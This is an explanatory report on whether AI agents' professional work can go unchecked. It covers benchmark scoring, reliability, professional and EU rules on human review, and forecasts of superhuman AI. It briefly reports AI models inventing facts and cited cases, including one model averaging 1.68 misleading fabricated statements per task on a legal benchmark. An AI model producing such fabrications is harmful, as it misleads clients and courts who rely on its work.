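# Does AI work still need supervision? The evidence on unsupervised AI output in professional work

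## What does it mean for AI to work without supervision?

Supervision of AI work is any steering, review or correction that a person does between giving an AI system a task and using the result. An accountant who reads an AI-written tax memo before it goes to the client is supervising. If she forwards it unread, the client receives unsupervised output, meaning work used exactly as the AI delivered it. Most people and organisations that use AI for professional work assume that a human has to check the result. Some forecasters expect that unsupervised AI will soon produce better work than people do. Much of the evidence on whether AI needs supervision consists of test scores, which measure quite different things.

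When AI works unsupervised, a person still chooses the job, writes the brief and supplies the files, but the AI then works alone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models) for the research group Epoch AI. In all three, the AI gets one prompt and hands over one set of outputs without further input, whereas people at work usually go back and forth with a client about what the client wants. Work is still unsupervised if a program tests it but no person looks at it.

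### Agents and scaffolds

Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a request for an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or searching the web. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then produces its next step. The scaffold also supplies the model's instructions and memory. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, used a scaffold that repeats this loop with no human intervention until the agent signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit of 250 turns or eight hours.

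A score measures a model and its scaffold together, because the same model can do better or worse work in a different scaffold. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks in November and December 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in a scaffold named Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Scaffolds differ in instructions, tools and much else, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

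### Four degrees of supervision

Engineers were grading levels of automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant offers expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only at risky points, and an observer can watch the logs and press an emergency stop.

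Those levels describe supervision while the agent is working. Someone deciding whether to rely on a finished document also needs to know how people check it afterwards, because an agent can do a whole job by itself and a person may still read every page before anyone acts on it. Four coarser degrees are therefore more useful for judging finished work: steering at each step, review before use, spot checks after use, and no supervision.

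Suppose a firm that makes espresso machines for cafés is thinking of entering Portugal, and asks an agent for a market report with a spreadsheet that forecasts five years of sales. Early on, the agent takes its market size from a table that counts home machines as well as café machines. That figure is four times too high, so every number in the forecast is also four times too high.

When an analyst steers an agent at each step, she approves its sources before it builds anything on them. She knows the trade well enough to recognize an absurd figure, so she catches the error within ten minutes, but supervising the agent takes most of her afternoon.

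With review before use, the agent works overnight and the analyst reads the finished package in the morning. The formulas are right, the prose is fluent and the citation leads to a real table. She catches the error only if she opens that table and reads its heading. If she skims, the package has formally been reviewed, but the wrong forecast still goes to the board. Feng and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask how to prevent meaningless approvals at their approver level.

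Under spot checks, the report goes straight to the sales director, and a manager reads one in ten reports at the end of the month. He will probably not read this one, and even if he does, the firm may already have leased a warehouse in Porto because of it. Spot checks are better at exposing repeated faults, such as an agent mixing up home and café machines in every country report, which the firm can then fix in the instructions. The manager supervises the stream of reports, but each report is still, strictly speaking, unsupervised output.

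If no one supervises the AI, the head of the Portuguese office is the first to notice a problem, perhaps a year later when sales come in at a quarter of the forecast, and may well blame the sales team for it.

### Checkable and judgement-heavy tasks

An automatic test of the arithmetic would not have caught the espresso error, because the arithmetic was correct. Some work is far easier to test. A task is checkable when software can quickly test the result, as with code that has a test suite or a formal proof that a program can verify. A task is judgement-heavy when only an expert can assess the quality, often slowly and with some disagreement.

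Professional jobs tend to mix the two. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, sorts each requirement by how a grader can check it. In a task about renting a studio, a program recomputes the monthly cost, a second check compares the claimed rent with the listing page the agent cited, and an AI judge uses written standards to assess whether the recommendation is good. The espresso report can be divided the same way, into column totals, cited figures, and the judgment of whether entering Portugal is a sound idea.

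People agree less when the work requires more judgement. In the same study, two annotators who compared claims with cited web pages had a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two annotators who scored the quality of deliverables, kappa was 0.64. The scoring scales differ, so the comparison is only rough.

### How testers score the work

Some measures compare the AI's work with a human's. The automation rate, the main measure in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as a professional's. The win-or-tie rate, which researchers use with OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, is the share of blind comparisons in which expert graders rate the AI's work as good as or better than an expert's. Both rates depend on the quality of the human work,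 so a tie with a sloppy human report counts as a success, while a report that loses to an excellent one might still satisfy a paying client. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about whether graders in these comparisons think like a customer or respond to superficial features.

A rubric score doesn't require human work for comparison. Experts write a list of requirements, a grader marks each one as met or missed, and the score is the share met, usually weighted. If requirement $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $p_j$ is 1 when the work meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the weighted score is $\sum w_j p_j / \sum w_j$. Rubrics in MKA average about 71 requirements, with weights from 1 to 5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3%, the highest of the four models that Singh and colleagues tested.

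*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, introduced the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and runs models on the same tasks. METR (2026) clarified that the horizon measures the human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work independently. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 50% success rate matters most to anyone thinking of leaving the output unchecked, because a model with a five-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take skilled people five hours.

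Consistency is how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested each agent eight times on 480 banking, consulting and law tasks. In January 2026 the best agent tested, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of single attempts. It passed 36.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8) and 13.4% all eight times (Pass^8). If it had had the same 24% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about one task in 90,000. Its successes were therefore concentrated on certain tasks. It nearly always passed some, never passed many more, and had mixed results on the rest.

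Newer models score higher, and they also tend to get the same result when they repeat a case. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts in late 2026. It passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%, so its results varied between attempts in about a quarter of cases.

Which of these figures matters depends on whether software can recognise a correct answer. If it can, an agent can try eight times and keep the attempt that passes, so the "at least once in eight" figure is close to the success rate the user gets. Software can't easily check the espresso report, so the user either gets one attempt or has to read eight reports to find a good one.

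### Why 80% on a rubric can mean one usable report in ten

Suppose an agent writes ten market reports, and a client has ten requirements for each. The client accepts a report only if it meets all ten.

| Number of reports | Requirements met in each | Requirements met in total | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 of 10 | 56 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 14 | 0 |
| **10** | | **80 of 100** | **1 of 10** |

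The rubric score is 80%, but the acceptance rate is 10%. A rejected report may, for example, have nine good pages but give a market size four times the true figure.

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, published a legal benchmark in May 2026 that counts a task as complete only if the work meets every requirement. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that a deal report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version on 120 private tasks, described in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had the best result of July 2026, meeting 93.6% of the requirements and fully passing 14.2% of the tasks.

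Long rubrics make such gaps almost inevitable. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 requirements each. An agent with an independent 93.6% chance of meeting each requirement would meet all 60 about 2% of the time. Claude Fable 5 met every requirement considerably more often than that. If the private tasks are about as long, this suggests that its misses were concentrated in some of the documents.

A rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include. A later version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, gives no credit to a deliverable that contains an invented statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Among the top 15 entries in early December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of requirements, 96.0%, but averaged 1.68 such statements per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of requirements, averaged 0.06 such statements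 and scored 15.0%.

All-or-nothing grading can be too harsh, though. In one ShellBench task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files behind the choice. It picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220 times, mostly because its answers didn't name all the required files. Many people would have accepted the recommendation without the missing file names. Graders also make mistakes, and wrongly marking one requirement as unmet is enough to fail a good piece of work. When human annotators rechecked a sample of verdicts from ShellBench's AI judge, they upheld only 64 of the 80 fails in the sample.

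How much a strict pass rate means therefore depends on how the experts wrote the list. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) includes only requirements that attorneys judged individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a correct answer, so an answer that misses one is wrong. *BankerToolBench* (2026) uses rubrics written by bankers, which include "nice to have" items with a weight of 1 as well as critical items with a weight of 10. Failing a report over a nice-to-have item would be unreasonable. But the rubrics average 150 items, and if the typical weight were 4, missing one critical item would lower the weighted score by less than two points out of 100.

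An average score of 80% could come from eight perfect reports and two blank ones, or from ten reports that each miss two requirements, so the acceptance rate could be anything from zero to 80%. Even a client who knows the acceptance rate can't tell which reports to accept until somebody reads them, because the one good report in the table otherwise looks much like the other nine.

### Can do it, does it reliably, needs no check

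People discussing AI at work often confuse three claims: that AI can do a task, that people use AI for it, and that AI can do it reliably without supervision. A single good market report is enough to show that AI can write one, so one pass in eight attempts supports the first claim. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched hundreds of thousands of chatbot conversations to occupational tasks. It warns that a task's presence in the data doesn't show that AI can do it reliably or autonomously, because the user may have been experimenting or supervising heavily.

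The claim that AI writes market reports reliably is about every attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency, the same behaviour on repeated runs, from robustness, which is how well a system copes when conditions change. Long projects are a hard test of both. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recreates 11 professional projects in which each step uses the agent's own earlier files, so an uncorrected error can carry into later work. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, reached 90 out of 100 on half of the individual steps but averaged 65.0 on the final packages. All seven systems tested scored lower on the final package than on the steps.

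Whether a firm can use AI's market reports without checking them depends on how reliable they are, how much harm a bad one would do, and whether anything other than a human reader reveals the bad ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls part of this predictability, meaning whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Suppose two agents each write twenty reports a month. The first gets nineteen right but doesn't indicate which one is wrong, so a firm that can't accept a bad report has to read all twenty. The second gets only sixteen right but correctly flags the other four, so the firm can use sixteen reports unread.

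## Why is AI output assumed to need a human check?

Many firms would want someone to read those sixteen reports anyway. People have learned from experience that chatbots make things up, and only an expert can spot some errors. In some professions, a named person also has to answer for the work, however good it is. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", covers all of these quite different kinds of checking, and better AI would make some of them unnecessary much sooner than others.

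### Experience with early chatbots

Early chatbots stated falsehoods as fluently as facts. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reported in March 2025 that most chatbot users had discovered that the output needs a fact-checker. George Lee of Goldman Sachs told Axios that the company used human checkers, especially for sensitive work, because the technology is probabilistic, meaning the same request can produce different answers. Lawyers learned to check AI output after colleagues filed court documents that cited nonexistent cases.

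How relevant this experience is today depends on the model. In Artificial Analysis' legal test, GPT-6.2 Astra fabricated far less than Muse Spark 1.3, and people who began checking AI output in 2023 were using much weaker models than either. But GPT-6.2 Astra still produced about one misleading fabrication for every seventeen tasks, which is too many for a law firm that files documents without reading them.

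Good experience with a tool can also be a reason to check its output less. Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI, accepts that a tool built for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if past use gives the lawyer good reason to rely on it. When Mississippi's state bar adopted the same wording, a critic in the National Law Review objected that no bar should make trust the default for a technology "whose central professional risk is plausible falsehood".

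A lawyer's experience is fairly weak evidence, too. Suppose she checks 50 AI-written memos and finds no invented cases. A tool that invents a case in 6% of memos would still produce 50 clean memos about one time in twenty ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$), so she can't confidently rule out an error rate of 5 or 6%. The company that sells the tool may also replace the model next month. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers to reassess their systems periodically for this reason.

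### Errors that only an expert can see

Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The error in the espresso report was harder to catch, because only someone who knew the trade would find the market figure absurd. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, argue that experts use chatbots to try out ideas, whereas novices often treat them as oracles and struggle to notice mistakes. They add that methodically checking every AI suggestion can cancel out the time saved.

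This is a reason to have an expert check the work, but it gives little support for a check by whoever is free. A trainee who knows nothing about coffee equipment could review the Portugal report without noticing that its forecast is four times too high. Experiments with radiologists have found that even experts can misjudge when to trust an AI.

Some errors occur because the AI lacked relevant facts. The analyst may know that her firm is suing the only distributor that could service its machines in Lisbon, but nobody put that in the brief. Autor and Manyika list situational context and tacit knowledge among the things experts often bring and today's models lack. A more capable agent might ask about distributors before starting, and the firm could give it access to more files, so better AI and better briefing would close part of this gap.

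### Automation tools and collaboration tools

Autor and Manyika divide tools into two groups. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, are closed systems that work without oversight. Collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chain saws, need a user with the relevant skill. AI can be either, but in their view it can't be both in the same task. An agent that writes the Portugal report overnight is an automation tool. If it instead shows the analyst several possible market figures with their sources and lets her choose, it is a collaboration tool.

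Automation is meant to remove the user's need for expertise. Autor and Manyika argue that it fails to do this if an expert must still stand by to prevent a disaster, and that it may also weaken the skill the expert needs. Their example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its airspeed sensors iced over, the autopilot disengaged as designed, and a startled crew with little recent practice in flying by hand stalled a working aircraft. Similarly, an analyst who hasn't built a forecast herself for three years may no longer see at once that a market figure is absurd, though the comparison is loose because she has hours to read a forecast and the crew had minutes.

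Autor and Manyika oppose tools that take on a whole job when they can do only part of it. They don't object to automation that works, and they call it ridiculous to collaborate with a car's transmission or to pilot an office elevator from floor to floor. If they are right, an expert is needed only while the automation is incomplete, and how long that lasts depends on how fast AI improves. In August 2025, they thought AI probably wouldn't be ready, in any meaningful sense, for most of the next decade.

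### What the law and professional rules require

Someone can be accountable for AI output without having read it, just as a restaurant owner may be liable for a bad oyster she never inspected. Some rules only make a person responsible. Others require that a person be able to intervene, and a few require someone to approve each piece of work.

Lawyers face some of the strictest rules. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* notes that under Formal Opinion 512, lawyers remain fully responsible for a client's work whether or not they used AI. The State Bar of California's guidance goes further. Lawyers can't delegate professional judgment to an AI, they must review and approve all outputs, advice and filings, and they must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself. They must also provide more oversight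 as an agent's autonomy increases. These rules apply no matter how accurate the AI is.

California's rules of conduct may end up less demanding than the guidance. According to the ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*, the first draft would have made lawyers "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they used for a client. That duty would have applied equally to a brief and to an AI's sorting of 100,000 emails. The bar's ethics committee changed the wording after public comments. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains the June 2026 version, calls for professional judgment about inputs and outputs but limits explicit verification to the existence and accuracy of cited authorities. A second round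 of comments closed on August 6.

According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), a lawyer who uses an AI agent to deal with prospective clients has a duty to supervise the company that provides it, and the opinion doesn't treat the agent itself as an "assistant". That seems to mean choosing, testing and monitoring the service closely, more than reading every conversation.

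The EU's AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. People must confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum.

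These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most systems on the market by those dates, the duties will apply only if the design later changes significantly. An agent that writes market reports would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

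Medical devices are regulated products, so the 2028 date matters for them. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* concludes that AI-enabled devices fall under the Act's high-risk rules as well as EU device law. Makers will have to design these devices for human oversight, unless the Commission limits that duty because device law already gives equal protection. Designing for oversight is different from having a doctor read every result. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them.

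| Rule | What it demands of people | Would perfect accuracy lift the demand? |
|---|---|---|
| California guidance, court filings | A lawyer reviews and approves every document before it goes to the court | No |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | A lawyer answers for the work, and may verify less if she has good reason to rely on the tool | It could reduce the checking, but she would still be responsible |
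| EU Article 14, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match, with possible exemptions | No |
| EU Article 14, other high-risk systems | Someone is able to monitor, override and stop the system | No, but nobody has to read every output |

### How far law and capability come apart

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, tried to separate what the law requires from what AI can do. In October 2026 they had two Claude models rate how far it was technically feasible to delegate each of 18,796 tasks from a US database of occupations, using a four-level scale. At the first level, an AI agent has no useful role. At the second, it helps a person step by step. At the third, partial delegation, it can do substantial parts alone, but a person must still perform an essential step or review and correct the work before use. At the fourth, full delegation,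 a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. The models separately recorded whether law, a licence or professional liability requires a human to perform or sign the task, which the study calls the accountability barrier.

| Occupational group | Work that is at least partly delegable | Work with an accountability barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 81.8% | 35.5% |
| Clerical support workers | 78.3% | 10.8% |
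| Professionals | 69.9% | 44.8% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The percentages weight tasks by importance and frequency. Agents can take on a broadly similar share of clerical and professional work, but the accountability barrier is about four times as common in professional work. The totals don't show exactly how much delegable professional work also carries the barrier. But since 69.9% and 44.8% add up to 114.7%, the overlap must be between 14.7% and 44.8% of professional work. For that share, an agent could do a substantial part of the work, but a person would still have to perform or sign it.

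Legal barriers don't explain most of the remaining human involvement, though. Across world employment, 35.2% of task time is at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% is fully delegable. Every task of payroll clerks is at least partly delegable, but only 16.1% of their work is fully delegable, even though their group has the fewest accountability barriers. A more common obstacle in office work is the need for access to systems, data or places that an agent wouldn't normally reach, which the models flagged for 64% to 74% of the work in the four groups. Long tasks also tend to include at least one step that needs a person, which rules out full delegation. Full delegation was most likely for tasks that the models estimated would take a person about twelve minutes.

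All of these figures come from language models' judgments, including those about law, and they are sensitive to the choice of model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone put 35.3% of world task time at partial delegation or above, while Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 51.4%. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet's figure rose from 37.6% to 56.8% when the researchers used a standard prompt that described it as a coding agent with tools. The figures may also not fully separate legal limits from limits on capability. For example, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño keep a radiology report below full delegation partly because a licensed radiologist has to sign it.

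A group led by one of the two researchers also rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. The group put 50 tasks at full delegation, but the models' consensus put 42 of those at partial delegation. People and models mostly agreed that an agent could do the work, but the people were more willing to go without a human check.

### Oversight in name only

Requiring a human reviewer doesn't ensure that the reviewer checks anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" is often used like "greenwashing", to make a product look better without describing what happens. The phrase made sense for remotely controlled machines, where sensor readings travel to a person and the person's instructions travel back. Wilson and colleagues argue that decision-making systems have no such loop. A bank clerk may see an applicant's credit score and click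 "approve" four hundred times a day. The label doesn't show what information the clerk has, how long she has for each decision, or how often she overrules the system.

Organisations can have a legal reason to prefer a vague standard of human review. Some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may add a nominal reviewer to try to avoid them. Britain's data regulator says human input must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that researchers, suppliers and users of these systems rarely explain how they make it so. They also quote Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm.

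*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and incentives, and doesn't measure how many human checks are a formality. But it gives a good reason to ask for evidence that any particular check works. If a reviewer approved all 300 reports she received last quarter, the reports may have been excellent, or she may have stopped reading them. Her approval rate alone doesn't show which, but someone could test this by rereading a sample or slipping in a report with a known error.

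### Which reasons would better AI remove?

Users first learned to check AI output because models invented facts, and better AI would remove that reason. If a model stops inventing facts, nobody needs to check every document for them. Someone would still have to confirm that it has stopped, and test it again when the developer changes the model, but this requires checking only a sample of documents.

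Errors that only experts can see would also become rarer, but firms would probably keep checking for them longer. Firms need experts to find out whether the AI still makes these errors, and the rarer they are, the more work the experts must examine to estimate how often they occur. Errors from missing context would decline only to the extent that agents ask for the context they need and people provide it.

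However accurate AI became, the California lawyer's duty to approve filings and the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches would remain until legislators and professional bodies changed them. California's shift away from verifying every output suggests that professional bodies can be persuaded to require less checking. The EU's postponement is weaker evidence, because its main causes were late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements.

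Firms would also still be liable if AI improved, but liability doesn't always require a check. If bad reports became rare enough, a firm could accept the risk or insure against it and leave the reports unread. None of the rules described here requires the espresso-machine company to read its Portugal report. The company has the report checked because a mistake could cost it a warehouse lease, and it could stop once it had good evidence that mistakes were rare enough.

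## Who expects AI to outdo professionals unsupervised, and why?

Some forecasters expect AI to soon write reports that a firm's own analysts could neither match nor correct. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks there is about an even chance that AI will outdo the best human experts at virtually every task before 2028. The heads of the largest AI companies have made similar predictions.

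### What the forecasters expect

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

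Top-Expert-Dominating AI would leave human reviewers with little to add, because it would also be better than the experts at reviewing. A second AI would check the espresso company's Portugal report better than the analyst could. But the forecast covers only what AI will be able to do. Firms might not be using it without human review by 2028, and lawyers in California would still have to approve court filings.

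The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward that month, from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

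Laboratory leaders were saying such things well before November. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the AI Futures Project well known, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already written that the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In July 2026 he went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in Mapping Ignorance, *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI*, 2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress escapes human control.

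OpenAI, Altman's company, is more restrained in writing. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says that it too would work "under human supervision". Companies that sell AI have an interest in making bold predictions, so their leaders' remarks are weak evidence of when such systems will arrive.

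### The argument from doubling times

The best-known argument for these forecasts uses METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours of skilled human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the conference version of METR's original study, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in the spring of 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

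If that pace continues, the horizon will be $27 \times 2^{t/3.6}$ hours $t$ months after November 2026. The table shows when the horizon would reach longer stretches of human work at the recent pace and at the older, slower one.

| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A work week (40 hours) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| A work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
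| A work year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The argument also depends on a link from long tasks to whole jobs. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, supplies one in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra points out that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Most big software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, and a team can divide them up. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage others by handing out pieces, and together they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months.

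The trend holds up fairly well under statistical checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift every date in the table's middle column by only about four months.

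*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since o3, whose horizon was already beyond that easier range.

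### Half the time is not often enough

The dates in the table are for a 50% success rate. No firm would leave such unreliable work unchecked if a failure were costly, so the dates that matter for unsupervised work come later.

How much later depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. A model with even odds at 27 hours would then have odds of 4 to 1 (80%) at just under seven hours, 9 to 1 (90%) at three hours, and 99 to 1 (99%) at about 16 minutes. To have a 99% chance on a 40-hour task, a model would need a 50% horizon of 3,960 hours. The fast trend reaches that in January 2029, two years after the date in the table.

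For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expects success to fall much more gradually as tasks get longer. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that at the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. AI could therefore do some very large tasks years before it can do them dependably. If the two horizons were, say, 2,000 hours and 20 hours, going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length would take about 50 months at METR's current pace, compared with 24 months under the steeper curve.

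Nobody has measured the time-horizon trend at 99% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would require many more very short tasks. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

### Most of the tasks are checkable software work

METR's main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can test. METR bases its task times on skilled people who, like new hires or freelancers, have little background on the task. Someone who knew the project well would often finish sooner, so a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours may take a colleague far less time.

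METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. At the current pace, a field lags software by twelve months for each factor of ten by which its horizon is shorter, provided that it improves at the same rate.

In a November follow-up to its September report, OpenAI published data on how its agents handle work assigned by its own employees. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a finished model). The overall rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

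The gap is wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with what METR's chart would imply for equally capable models. It puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and the implied horizons at 33 and 41 times as long. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

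Some of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done. If 15% of what employees ask for is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he used.

A gap of 33 or 41 times, if real, is a little over five doublings, so if internal work were improving at METR's pace from a lower start, it would lag by about a year and a half. That would be a modest correction to the forecasts. A bigger problem for them is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the gap keeps growing, METR's chart will become less and less useful for predicting when office work can go unchecked.

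### The argument from faster AI research

The AI Futures Project no longer relies mainly on time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They began to look instead at how much AI speeds up the people who build it. If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further.

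Their November forecast leaned most heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

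- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027.

The methods disagree by well over a year, although they start from much the same evidence. That evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

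Even an accurate estimate would provide little direct evidence about unsupervised work, because Anthropic's researchers and its models produced the speed-up together. A firm can work much faster with AI while its staff still choose the projects and reject bad results. METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model, based on the access METR had in September. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

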